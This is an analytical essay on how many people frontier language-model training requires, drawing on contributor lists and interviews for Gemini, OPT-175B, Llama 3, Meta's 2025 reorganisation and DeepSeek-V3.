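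Product work makes the author list even longer. The Gemini app had more leads than the models did, and their areas included factuality, languages other than English, safety, serving (running the finished model for users) and programme management. Several of these leads worked only on evaluation. All this work matters to the app's users, but Google could have finished the pretraining run without most of it.

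Anyone who "had contributions to the project" and was partially involved could be credited, with no minimum amount of work. As more Google products use Gemini, more of the company's employees meet that description, even if the number of people who train the model stays the same.

Smaller models built from Gemini also have long author lists. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits almost 90 people for a model, built from an existing Gemini model, that turns text, pictures and other material into lists of numbers, mainly so that software can search that material. Two of them, Anja Hauth and Sahil Dua, are also on the lists for the original Gemini and for Gemma 4, a family of open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters). Adding up the lists in Google's reports would therefore count some people more than once.

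The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) lists 76 core contributors and about 245 contributors, around a tenth as many people as the Gemini 2.5 report. The Gemma report covers five models with between 2.3 and 31 billion parameters. The largest ranked 43rd in June 2026 on Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers from two models, so Gemma isn't at the frontier. It was still a substantial project, since Google trained that model on 10,240 chips.

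Gemma 4's list of 320 people is shorter partly because its developers inherited so much from Gemini, just as a repeat of GPT-4 would need fewer people than the original. Google's Gemma models draw on the research and technology behind Gemini, and Gemma 4 uses the same tokenizer and much of the same training software. The list therefore doesn't show that 320 people could build such a model from nothing. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, is listed simply as a contributor to Gemma 4, as are Borgeaud and Feinberg. They may be there for work on Gemini that Gemma reused, or because they oversaw the people who did the work.

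### The 150 to 200 who work on pretraining

Borgeaud was a co-lead for text on the first Gemini and later became a pretraining lead for Gemini 3. Matt Turck interviewed him in December 2025 for the podcast episode *DeepMind Gemini 3 Lead* (2025). TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3* quotes him as saying that "maybe 150-200 people" worked on pretraining day to day, across data, model, infrastructure and evaluation.

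The figure of 150 to 200 is much more useful than the length of a contributor list, because it leaves out post-training and the app and counts people who do the work daily. 68 people appear on GPT-4's pretraining lists, and some of them probably worked on it only occasionally. Google therefore seems to have had at least two or three times as many people working on pretraining in 2025 as OpenAI had in 2022. Some of Google's group were presumably also preparing later models, so not all of their work went into Gemini 3.

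Borgeaud called coordinating so many people "actually quite complicated". Everyone's changes have to end up in the same model, and according to TeamDay's summary, he thinks progress by the whole group matters more than a few people racing ahead. He also described a budget for complexity. Every new technique makes the system harder to understand and adds some risk to the run, so the group often prefers a slightly worse version of an idea if it is simpler. Such a budget is meant to prevent faults like the one Cai and colleagues found in the Shanghai model, where a change in one part of the software interacted badly with the optimiser.

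Much of the daily work sounds routine. Borgeaud mentioned running and monitoring experiments, analysing data and collecting results, and he expected AI agents to speed this up. He found forming hypotheses and designing new experiments more interesting. If his description is typical, many of the 150 to 200 people spend much of their time on tasks that a colleague could take over fairly easily.

He also attributed the gains in Gemini 3 to many improvements combined. In a written summary of the interview, yfgit2012 (2026) credits incremental work by hundreds of people, with no single breakthrough. The summary gets Borgeaud's name wrong, so its details may be unreliable, but this point fits TeamDay's quotes.

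If gains do arrive this way, the group can matter a great deal even though hardly anyone in it is essential. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 150 people finds one change that makes training 0.5 per cent more efficient. Together they slightly more than double its efficiency, because 1.005¹⁵⁰ is about 2.1. If one of them leaves beforehand, Google loses half a per cent. If 75 leave, the gain falls to a factor of about 1.45, and Google can still do the run but has to pay for roughly 45 per cent more computing power to get the same model, which would be expensive.

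The example is too simple, because some people maintain things the run can't do without, such as the pipeline that feeds it data. Still, it suggests that the minimum team size depends heavily on how good the model has to be. A group of 75 might train a respectable model that is no longer at the frontier, because a rival with 150 people found twice as many improvements.

Borgeaud said that about 150 to 200 people were working on Gemini 3, not that it needed that many. Someone who helps lead a group of that size also isn't especially likely to say publicly that half as many people would be enough.

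### Five people on a rotation

Feinberg's number is much smaller because he was describing a much narrower job. He leads an area of pretraining at Google DeepMind, and his team is responsible for Flash, a line of Gemini models designed to be fast and cheap to run. In The Peterman Post's interview *Google DeepMind Pre-Training Lead*, he recalled that the run for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the largest Flash model up to then, took 40 days and that "we probably had five people on the rotation."

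lzwjava, in *Pretraining Shrinks to 5-Person Teams*, an AI-generated page, repeats this as a claim that five people can handle the pretraining of Gemini 2.0, and adds that everyone else is overhead. Feinberg said neither thing. He was talking about one model in the Gemini 2.0 family, and about the people who kept its training job alive once it had started.

Members of the rotation handed over to each other daily, with shifts split between Paris and Mountain View, California. They kept training stable and made sure the programs supplying data didn't slow it down. If data was missing or wrongly indexed, they had to write a fix quickly, because thousands of chips might be idle or doing useless work.

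With one person on duty at a time, each of the five would have covered 192 of the 960 hours in forty days, or about 34 hours a week. That is an ordinary working week, but Feinberg remembers "grueling work" and very little sleep. Probably more than one person was often needed at once, or the five also had to keep up with their other work. He says that pretraining researchers at Google are responsible for both designing models and keeping the runs going, and that the two roles can't be separated. The team of five therefore seems to have been close to its limit.

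Looking after a run might be easier now. Feinberg said it was very interactive "at the time". The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes a method from Gemini 2.5 that lets a run continue with fewer chips when some fail, which cuts the delay from many minutes to a few seconds. Google used this method for the larger Gemma 4 models.

The rotation also began after other people had settled some difficult questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash is a mixture of experts, like the Shanghai model, and has so many parameters that Google has to spread it over several chips to answer users. If each chip holds different sub-networks, tokens have to travel between chips at every layer, which makes answers slow. Geng Yan, who worked for Feinberg, developed a way to avoid this with Rahul Arya and some colleagues in Israel. They put different layers on different chips, so that one chip could process the second layer for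 the first thousand tokens of a request while another processed the first layer for the next thousand. The chips could then communicate while they were computing.

This made a mixture of experts fast enough for Google Search, and Feinberg's team decided to train one. He had earlier tried the same general technique on a model without experts, but dropped it because it didn't help. So a handful of people changed what kind of model Google trained, whether or not any of them were later on the rotation. Someone else at Google might have had the idea a few months later, but we can't tell by counting the people on shift.

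Flash models also rely on work outside their own runs. Feinberg's team specialises in distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger one. He doubts that Gemini 3 Flash would have been as good without several rewrites of the distillation software, and a single rewrite might take four months. A full count for a distilled model would also have to include at least some of the people who trained the larger model.

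### People Google could not spare

No one asked Borgeaud or Feinberg how many people would have to leave to stop a Gemini run. Feinberg's five were enough to look after one, at least with the rest of Google supporting them, but losing those five wouldn't necessarily have stopped it. If 30 of Google's pretraining staff could have joined the rotation and any five were enough, 26 would have had to leave before Google had too few. GPT-4 had 24 people on its list for looking after the run, so a pool of 30 seems plausible for a pretraining group of 150 to 200.

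The more likely weak points are specialised skills. Feinberg says that every frontier laboratory badly wants engineers who can write kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations efficiently on a chip. A new architecture often needs new kernels. If only three people at Google could write a particular kernel in time, they would form a much smaller blocking group than the 26, and probably nobody outside the company would know. Those three could be core contributors or in the lowest tier with JAX's developers.

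Google has an unusually large number of engineers to draw replacements from. Feinberg gives the example of Nate Lintz, who worked on Search and helped it use Gemini models before joining Feinberg's team. Lintz now runs much of the team's work on designing Flash models that are cheap to serve. He was one of about 550 people listed simply as contributors on the first Gemini author list.

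## Meta, from OPT-175B to Llama 3 and the 2025 reorganisation

Meta has published more than OpenAI or Google about what it takes to keep a training run going. While training OPT-175B, released in 2022, engineers restarted the run by hand about once every two days. Two years later, the largest Llama 3 model was trained on about 16 times as many chips, and software handled almost every failure. The run needed much less attention, but Meta's contributor lists grew from 19 names to about 560 over the same period.

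### OPT-175B and its logbook

OPT-175B was Meta's attempt to match GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in 2020. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) has 19 authors, who thank nine other people for clearing infrastructure problems. The team largely copied GPT-3's published size and settings, which spared them much of the design work. The model was no longer at the frontier when it came out, so the run was closer to a repeat of GPT-3's than to a new one, although the team did not have OpenAI's software.

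Meta also released the team's 114-page logbook of day-to-day notes. According to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), one purpose was to show how much extra work people have to do when the machines or the training itself become unstable.

Over about two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts of the OPT-175B run, and the team swapped out more than 100 machines. The run used 992 GPUs, or 124 machines at the usual eight GPUs each, so the number of swaps equalled at least four fifths of the cluster, though some machines may have been swapped out more than once. For a manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested the machines to find the bad ones, removed those and resumed from the last checkpoint.

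Zhang and colleagues estimate that software handled another 70 or more restarts. They subtracted the number of manual restarts from the number of machines replaced, which works only if each restart replaced about one machine. If people often replaced several at once, software handled fewer restarts than estimated.

The training loss was a harder problem than broken machines. It diverged several times, meaning it climbed when it should have been falling. The team could usually recover by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. They looked for a checkpoint where the loss scalar, a multiplier that keeps very small numbers from being rounded to zero, had not yet collapsed, and after which the numbers in the model's last layer would shrink instead of growing without limit. They also tried a simpler optimiser, but it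 stopped making progress, so they switched back. This work took judgement that a technician following a checklist probably couldn't have supplied.

*Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes that draws on the logbook, describes people spending large parts of the day watching the curves. It also quotes the team's reason for hurrying, which was that idle machines cost $2,500 an hour. At the median pay that Cottier and colleagues used, $330,000 a year, an engineer costs about $165 an hour, so an idle cluster cost as much as 15 engineers. A failure at midnight that nobody noticed until eight would have cost Meta $20,000, so it was clearly worth paying somebody to be awake. Even so, the 33 days of training given in the notes took about two months to complete.

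### From 68 names to about 560

| Model | Top tier | Other contributors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (2022) | No tiers | No tiers | 19 |
| First Llama (2023) | No tiers | No tiers | 14 |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 41 | 27 | 68 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 236 | about 320 | about 560 |

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists 13 leaders and 28 core contributors, who together make up the top tier for Llama 2. Llama 3's largest model took almost 50 times as much computation as Llama 2's, while the number of names rose about eightfold.

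Part of that rise comes from more generous crediting. Touvron and colleagues thank 14 people who worked on legal matters, policy, communications, marketing and privacy, but don't count them as contributors. Ten of those 14 are credited as contributors to Llama 3. Touvron and colleagues also thank "the many members of our infrastructure team", whom they call key to the training's success, but don't name most of them. Llama 3 also involved more work, including experiments with images, video and speech.

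Llama 3's contributor list is unusually informative because Meta set a minimum for each tier. Core contributors worked on Llama 3 for at least two thirds of the project's duration, and contributors for at least a fifth. If that means full-time work, the list implies a total of between about 220 and 450 full-time equivalents. The low figure is the total if everyone worked the minimum for their tier, and the high figure is the total if core contributors worked for the whole project and everyone else for just under two thirds of it. Both are several times the 57 or 81 that the same kind of calculation gave for GPT-4. But on a loose reading, someone who worked one day a week for the whole project could count as core, so even the low figure may be too high.

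Meta doesn't give roles for Llama 3's contributors, so readers can't identify the pretraining staff as they can from OpenAI's credits. The lists do show that much of the experience from Llama 2 carried over. Of the 68 people credited on Llama 2, 45 became core contributors to Llama 3, including all 13 of Llama 2's leaders, and another seven are in the lower tier of contributors. Llama 3's list includes only three of the 19 OPT authors and five of the 14 from the first Llama. Several of the others had left Meta. Naman Goyal is the only person on all four lists. Most of what the OPT team learned from its two months of restarts must therefore have reached Llama 3 through code, documents and colleagues.

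### 419 failures in 54 days

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of pretraining the 405-billion-parameter model. Of these, 47 were planned, either for maintenance or because operators wanted to change a setting or the data. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. The paper attributes about 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. GPUs accounted for roughly six in ten of the 419, and software bugs for 54. The run still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training, with only three significant manual interventions.

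If people had handled a third of the unexpected failures, as they apparently did for OPT, they would have had about 140 to fix, or between two and three a day. They would also have been too slow, because ten per cent of 54 days is about 130 hours, or less than 17 minutes for each of the 466 interruptions. An engineer woken at night might need that long just to find out what had happened.

Recovery without people works roughly like this:

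1. The job regularly saves a checkpoint. Each GPU writes out its own share of the model's state, between 1 megabyte and 4 gigabytes. A usable checkpoint also needs the optimiser's state and the run's position in the data, or the model will skip some text or see it twice. Frequent checkpoints mean less lost work, but thousands of GPUs writing at once can swamp the storage, so Meta's engineers worked on shortening the pause.
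2. Software notices that something is wrong. A crash is obvious, but a GPU can also stop responding without returning an error, and all the others then wait for it. Meta's software kept a running record of communication between GPUs, and it raised an alarm when an exchange took too long.
3. Health checks identify the faulty machine, and the scheduler, the program that assigns machines to jobs, replaces it with a working one.
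4. All the GPUs load the last good checkpoint together and carry on. If the same failure keeps recurring, a limit on retries stops the job from restarting for ever.

Some faults get past the second step, such as a GPU that is slow but still works. Slow exchanges among a few GPUs can hold up a whole job (Meta, 2024), and the delay looks like a network problem because that is where the other GPUs are waiting. Meta built a tool that ranked the most suspicious groups of GPUs, and people investigated the top few. The figure of three interventions probably leaves out this work, since it covers only interruptions that took "significant" effort, which Meta doesn't define. A restart doesn't fix a software bug, so somebody presumably fixed at least some of the 54.

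Automation was only one reason the Llama 3 run went more smoothly. Meta chose a standard dense architecture, in which every token passes through the whole model, over a mixture of experts because it expected training to be more stable. The loss rarely spiked, and the team never had to intervene to correct a divergence, whereas the OPT team had done so repeatedly. The hardware also seems to have been more reliable. OPT had about 105 restarts from hardware faults on 992 GPUs in two months, while Llama 3 had about 330 hardware failures on up to 16,384 GPUs in 54 days. Per GPU, Llama 3 had roughly a fifth to under half as many, depending on how long it ran on the full number.

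All this automation reduces the number of people on watch, but not the number who have to understand the system, which it may increase. OPT's engineers could find a bad machine by running tests and replace it by hand. Llama 3 depended on Meta's own scheduler, file system, and version of the library that GPUs use to communicate, which its engineers had designed to work closely with PyTorch. Automation can recover only from the failures its builders planned for. When a different kind of failure occurs, or the automation itself fails, knowing how to restart the job may be of little use, and Meta needs someone who knows why the software behaves as it does.

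Many of those people are outside the core team. Thirteen people wrote Meta's paper on its scheduler, MAST. Three are on Llama 3's contributor list, all in the lower tier, and the other ten aren't on it. They had presumably finished most of the work before Llama 3 began, much like the engineers who wrote JAX for Google. Automation can therefore shrink the smallest sufficient team while leaving the smallest blocking group the same size. It can even shrink the blocking group, if only a handful of people can repair a tool that replaced a manual procedure.

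But this knowledge is spreading. In a lecture at Argonne National Laboratory, *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, Foreman (2026) set aside about half an hour for starting a run and an hour for keeping it running, including checkpoints and automatic restarts. A company that lost its recovery specialists today could hire people who know the general methods, but they would have to learn the company's own tools.

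### Why core modelling teams stay small

Running the job takes few people, and Nathan Lambert, the Ai2 researcher who writes Interconnects, argues that the central design decisions can't be split among hundreds of people either. A laboratory does only a few large pretraining runs a year, and every improvement has to go into one of them. Changes to the architecture, optimiser and data affect each other, so whoever approves one has to know about the rest. If two groups each settled half of the design, someone would still have to check that the halves worked together, so one person or a small team would still need to understand the whole design.

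Communication also gets harder quickly as a team grows. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a hundred form 4,950. Lambert recommends keeping the core team in one room if it will fit.

Other work is much easier to divide. One person can write a test of programming ability without knowing how a colleague filters French web pages. Lambert advises enlarging teams only where people don't need to design things together, which he says is true of data acquisition, evaluation and many product decisions. Llama 3 fits this fairly well. A separate team prepared the pretraining data, and only a few researchers who had no part in developing the model could run the human evaluations. Meta separated these groups to keep test questions out of the training data and to keep the evaluations trustworthy.

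Lambert also argues that internal politics can keep a laboratory from combining plenty of good research into a good model. Leaders need to hear from the people running experiments whether an idea works, but large organisations tend to distort that information. Managers defend their territory, or hold up a release until it includes something from their own group. Given the long gaps between Meta's releases, Lambert thought the company was still looking for a culture that made full use of its talent and resources.

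This account rests partly on off-the-record conversations with leaders of frontier laboratories, which outsiders can't check, and those leaders may have a flattering view of how their own teams work. Lambert also doesn't give a number for "small". At Google it might mean the 150 to 200 people Borgeaud described, or a much smaller group within them that makes the final choices. He excludes most of the staff of the leading AI companies from his recommendations. His argument supports the idea that a small group makes the decisions, but several hundred people could still be doing work that the run needs.

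He also concedes that some knowledge will inevitably stay with the best employees, because they know so much. A small core team makes decisions faster, but each departure harms it more.

### The 2025 reorganisation

Meta soon acted on the case for small teams, after the first Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, were poorly received. Meta had advertised a high Arena rank for one of them, Maverick, but it had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version people could download ranked far lower. Meta also postponed Behemoth, a much larger model it had already previewed. It didn't publish a contributor list for Llama 4 like the one for Llama 3, so it is hard to tell whether the team had grown too large or had made some bad technical choices.

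In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, moved the company's AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Alexandr Wang came to lead it from Scale AI, a data company in which Meta bought a 49 per cent stake for about $14 billion. On an earnings call in July, Zuckerberg said he had become more convinced that small, talent-dense teams were best for frontier research. He also said in an interview that he wanted the smallest group that could hold the whole system in their heads. This closely resembles Lambert's argument that some decisions can't be divided among people.

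Within the division, a group called TBD Lab took over the largest models. In September, Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, said it had a few dozen researchers and engineers. The next month Meta cut about 600 jobs in the division, but none in TBD Lab. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision.

The division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. It was far better than Llama 4 and came close to the leading models of the time. Meta said the new methods could reach Maverick's level with less than a tenth of the computing power. At first sight this is good evidence for small teams, because a few dozen people did what a much larger organisation had failed to do.

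But Meta changed nearly everything else in the same months. It hired experienced researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other rivals, reportedly offering a few researchers more than $100 million each, and the new hires brought knowledge that the Llama teams may not have had. Its capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025, much of it on data centres and chips. Zuckerberg promised the division more computing power per researcher than any competitor had, which depends partly on having fewer researchers but also on buying more chips. The new group had different leaders and rebuilt much of the training software. The field had also had another year to improve its methods, so even the old organisation would probably have produced something better than Llama 4.

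A comparison with the same people, pay and chips in a larger team would settle the question, but nobody ran one, so I draw a narrower conclusion from the case.

The few dozen people in TBD Lab also relied on a separate infrastructure group, Meta's data centres and tools like those that had kept Llama 3's training running, so the lab's headcount is not the minimum number of people needed to train a frontier model.

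The episode is better evidence of how long it takes to replace a team. Meta started recruiting in earnest around June 2025 and had a competitive model about ten months later. A company with enough money, working clusters and rivals to hire from can apparently rebuild its core modelling team in less than a year. Rebuilding would take longer if the infrastructure staff had left too, or if the people it wanted to hire were also refusing to do the work.

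## DeepSeek-V3 and whether a few hundred people are enough

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known case for small teams. DeepSeek, a Chinese company then less than two years old, released the open-weight model in December 2024, and it matched or beat GPT-4o on most published tests. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits fewer than 200 people and puts the cost of training at $5.576 million. Many readers concluded from these figures that frontier work needs a few hundred people at most and that the big American laboratories are overstaffed.

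### Who is on the lists

DeepSeek lists V3's contributors under three headings: research and engineering (150 names), data annotation (31), and business and compliance (18). That makes 199 entries for 197 people, because Yanhong Xu appears under both engineering and annotation, and Shengfeng Ye under both engineering and business. Asterisks mark ten researchers and engineers who had already left.

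DeepSeek gives no tiers, hours or specialities, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 150 worked on the pretraining run. Some of them presumably worked on post-training, or on the software that runs the finished model for users. OpenAI's six pretraining lists for GPT-4 had 68 people, less than half as many.

DeepSeek-V3's full list of names is between a quarter and a third shorter than the lists for GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model. GPT-4 had 284 contributors, and Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, counted 265 authors on o1's system card. The gap is large only in comparison with the first Gemini, for which Google listed 1,350 names.

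DeepSeek's author lists also seem to cover much of its staff. Zegart and Johnston found 223 different authors on five DeepSeek papers published in about a year, and by their counts the average author was on three of the five. DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1 came out a month after V3's and credits 194 people, almost as many as V3's. Most of these people can't have worked full time on both models at once, so V3 probably took well under 197 full-time equivalents.

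### The run and its price

V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s. Nvidia made the H800, a version of its H100 chip with slower connections, to sell in China under American export rules. Pretraining took 3.7 days per trillion tokens, or about 54 days in total. Llama 3 used up to eight times as many chips.

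| Stage | GPU-hours | Price at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the context (teaching the model to handle longer inputs) | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek says the total covers only V3's official training and leaves out earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries, because it is only chip-hours multiplied by a price. At the $330,000 a year that Cottier and colleagues assumed for American laboratories, 150 engineers would cost about $7.7 million over the 57 days that the three stages took, which is more than the computing cost. DeepSeek may well have paid lower salaries, but it also employed the engineers for much longer than 57 days.

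Zegart and Johnston write that experts put the true cost of the computing closer to half a billion dollars, about 90 times DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million. That estimate presumably includes buying chips that DeepSeek also used for other work, so it's closer to the cost of having such a laboratory. DeepSeek's figure covers only one training run by an existing laboratory. The headcount similarly leaves out people whose work DeepSeek could rely on.

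The run seems to have needed little intervention. DeepSeek reports that it had no loss spikes it couldn't recover from and never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint, which the OPT team had to do several times. The run's modest size also helped. If DeepSeek's 2,048 chips had failed as often as Llama 3's, they would have caused about 52 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one a day. A rotation of five people, like the one Feinberg remembers at Google, could probably have handled that.

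### What the engineers built

V3 was cheap to train largely because of engineering that DeepSeek did itself. Three pieces of it mattered most.

DeepSeek did most of V3's heavy training calculations with 8-bit numbers, in a format called FP8, where developers usually use 16 bits. FP8 numbers take half the memory, and chips can multiply them faster. But 8 bits can represent at most 256 different values, so rounding errors are much larger. The usual remedy is to give each group of numbers its own scale, but then one extreme value makes the rounding coarser for the rest of its group. DeepSeek's engineers kept the groups small, using strips of 128 numbers for the values passing through the network and 128-by-128 squares for the parameters. They also added up the results in higher precision.

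The engineers first checked this on two smaller models, with about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. In both, the loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of a 16-bit version's. The strips have to run one way when the model makes a prediction and the other way when the software works out how to correct it. This is awkward to program, so the engineers tried using squares for the correction step as well. A 16-billion-parameter model trained this way on about 300 billion tokens diverged. They suspected that the corrections vary too much from one token to the next for neighbouring tokens to share a scale. A programmer who knew the chips but not the mathematics of training might have made this change to simplify the code.

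Communication between chips was another problem. Like Gemini 2.0 Flash, V3 is a mixture of experts, so tokens have to travel between chips to reach their experts, which took a long time over the H800's slow connections. The engineers designed a schedule called DualPipe, which feeds pieces of work through the chain of chips from both ends, so that a chip can compute with one piece while another is in transit. They also wrote their own communication kernels for the links within and between machines. As a result, nearly all the communication happened while the chips were computing.

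The last piece was load balancing. If too many tokens go to the same expert, its chips fall behind and the rest wait. Developers normally add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse, because it is then partly learning to spread tokens evenly instead of learning to predict text. DeepSeek mostly used a correction outside the objective:

g′ᵢ = sᵢ if sᵢ + bᵢ is among the K highest such sums, and 0 otherwise

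Here sᵢ is a score for how well expert i suits the token, bᵢ is that expert's bias, and K is the number of experts each token uses. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by a small fixed amount and raises the bias of each underloaded one. Suppose each token uses one expert, and a token scores 0.50 with a busy expert and 0.48 with an idle one. Once their biases reach −0.02 and +0.02, the sums are 0.48 and 0.50, and the token goes to the idle expert. The bias affects only which experts are chosen, and the weight on each expert's answer still comes from the original score (the model rescales these weights when a token uses several experts). DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

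These pieces depend on each other. Balancing affects how much data the chips exchange, the schedule is designed for a certain ratio of calculation to communication, and lower precision changes both. Somebody who understands only one piece can easily break another, as happened in the Shanghai team's second pilot. DeepSeek would probably have gained less from fifty more programmers who each knew one part than from five who knew several.

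*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on V3's successor, cites a paper on the balancing method with five authors and a library for 8-bit multiplication that also has five authors. Chenggang Zhao is on both, so there are nine people in total. Others must have helped to get the methods working in the real run, but nine is still a small fraction of 150.

### Does it follow that a few hundred are enough?

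Spelled out, the argument from DeepSeek goes something like this:

1. V3 was a frontier model when DeepSeek released it.
2. Fewer than 200 people made it.
3. Other frontier models don't need many more people than V3 did, so most of the extra staff at larger laboratories do something else.
4. Therefore a few hundred people are enough for a frontier model.

V3 only just counts as a frontier model. In DeepSeek's own tests, it beat the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on all six benchmarks that the company put on its front page, and split them evenly with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. V3 scored 90.2 per cent to Claude's 78.3 on a set of mathematics problems, but 42.0 per cent to Claude's 50.8 on fixing real software bugs. However, three weeks before V3, OpenAI had released o1, a reasoning model that was generally stronger at hard problems. DeepSeek claimed the lead in mathematics only among models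 that don't reason at length. Its own reasoning model, R1, roughly caught up with o1 in January 2025.

The claim that fewer than 200 people made V3 leaves out the people whose earlier work they built on, some of which was public. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out that Google had used a mixture of experts for translation in 2020, and that the French company Mistral had released Mixtral, a language model of this kind, about a year before V3. DeepSeek also relied on Nvidia's software and on open-source tools, whose programmers are not on any of its lists.

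V3 also built on DeepSeek's own earlier work. Its basic architecture, including a way of compressing the information the model stores about a text to save memory, had already worked in DeepSeek-V2. V3 also learned to reason partly by distillation from a model in the R1 series, and the 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training can hardly include that model's training. But counting the people behind these earlier models adds surprisingly few names, because most of them also worked on V3. All five papers together have 223 authors. DeepSeek's first paper also credited 53 non-author staff in business, compliance, annotation and design, 13 of whom aren't authors on any of the later four. Including those 13 brings the total to 236.

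The parent company's contribution is harder to count. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that set up and funded DeepSeek, had built a cluster of about 10,000 older Nvidia chips before DeepSeek existed. DeepSeek therefore started with money, machines and engineers who had run a large cluster, all of which a new company would have to find. Some of those engineers are probably among the 150, but High-Flyer's other staff aren't.

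In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs of distillation, meaning that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, but it didn't publish the evidence, and the claim is disputed. If the claim is right, V3 relied partly on the work of OpenAI employees, who aren't included in any count of the people behind it. Distillation wouldn't explain V3's low-precision training or communication schedule, because nobody can learn those from a chatbot's answers.

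DeepSeek's defenders can fairly reply that every laboratory inherits earlier work. OpenAI built GPT-4 on the transformer, which Google researchers had published in 2017, and Meta and Google also relied on existing software. If DeepSeek's headcount is invalid because it leaves out the people behind earlier work, so is every other laboratory's, and a full count for any run would have to include the whole computer industry. It makes more sense to ask how many people a laboratory needs, given the resources laboratories normally have. By that standard, DeepSeek's use of public methods and open software doesn't invalidate its headcount, and its use of its parent company's cluster probably doesn't either, since every frontier laboratory has a rich backer.

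A better objection is that DeepSeek was following other labs. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, told the university's institute for human-centred AI that o1 had been a "proof of existence of a solution" and that it was then only a matter of time before others found one too. Choi was talking about R1, but the point applies at least as well to V3, which came 21 months after GPT-4. A follower can skip the ideas the leader tried and abandoned, and some of the leader's extra staff may have been working on those.

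Yet some of the work on V3 was new. DeepSeek says nobody had shown before that 8-bit training works on a model this large, and its engineers had no record of what the loss should look like. GPT-4, which did lead the field, also had only a few hundred credited people, so the evidence that a few hundred can be enough isn't limited to models that followed others.

Many of the extra people at other labs do seem to be doing other work. V3 handles only text, for example, so DeepSeek didn't need the specialists in images, audio and video that Google needed for Gemini. But some of the extra people do work that a frontier run may need. Borgeaud's 150 to 200 people at Google worked on pretraining alone, while DeepSeek's 150 covered everything technical. Google could possibly manage with half as many, or Gemini 3, which came out a year later than V3, may have needed them because the easy improvements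 had already been made.

The argument makes a fairly good case that a company with an existing cluster, money and its own training software could build a model close to the frontier in 2024 with about 200 credited people. The smallest team that could have built V3 was no larger than that, apart from anyone the lists leave out, and it could have been far smaller. The argument doesn't show that the same number would be enough to build the leading model, or would still be enough today.

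It also doesn't show how many people could stop a run. Two engineers might have been able to if nobody else understood the communication kernels.

### Who the authors are

DeepSeek's critics and admirers both tended to describe its staff as young and untested. Zegart and Johnston checked this with OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research publications. They found 211 of the 223 authors and had records of past employers and universities for 201.

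Of those 201, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions. The other 90 had some experience abroad, including 49 with ties to the United States, though 31 of those 49 spent just a year there. The typical author had 249 citations, and half had published at least 24 works. For o1, the median author had 338 citations but slightly fewer highly cited papers. The two teams look similar by these measures, which makes it less likely that DeepSeek got by with fewer people because each was exceptional.

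Zegart and Johnston also found 31 people who were on all five papers, and called them the key team. Another 50 were on four papers, and only 22 were on just one. The third paper, on a model for programming, had only 39 contributors, so anyone who wasn't among them could be on four at most. DeepSeek therefore had a stable group of about 80 people who worked on one model after another. Several of its methods carried over from V2 to V3, and this group would have known from experience how they behaved. These are plausibly the people who mattered most, although people who stay a long time aren't necessarily hard to replace.

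The career data may be unreliable because many Chinese researchers share a name, and the catalogue seems to have merged some of their records. It places DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and a fuel cell company. It also shows Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although as far as anyone knows his career has been in China. Mistakes like these would exaggerate foreign experience and publication records. The counts of authors on each paper are more reliable because they come from DeepSeek's own lists.

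### Larger lists since V3

DeepSeek's technical staff has grown with each main model.

| Model | Research and engineering | Data annotation | Business and compliance | Different names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 (May 2024) | 107 | 32 | 19 | 156 |
| V3 (December 2024) | 150 | 31 | 18 | 197 |
| V4 (April 2026) | 270 | No list | 48 | 317 |

People may still have been annotating data even though the annotation list is missing. Three of V3's annotators are now listed under business and compliance, so DeepSeek may have moved the work or renamed it. DeepSeek also thanks a group of testers but names only one of them.

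An update from the Hoover Institution (2026), where Zegart works, adds V4 and the December 2025 report on V3.2 to the original five papers. It counts 356 authors, 31 of whom are on all seven. They can't be the same 31 people as the original key team, because one member of that team, Fuli Luo, isn't on V4's author list. The team's other 30 members are on the list, three of them with asterisks.

Retention looks high beyond that group as well. Of the 140 engineers on V3's list who hadn't left, at least 121 are on V4's list without an asterisk, more than a year later. The number is possibly as high as 125, because four people who used initials in the earlier report seem to give full names in the later one. Yiyang Ma, one of the ten who had left, is back. DeepSeek also added about 140 engineers to the team.

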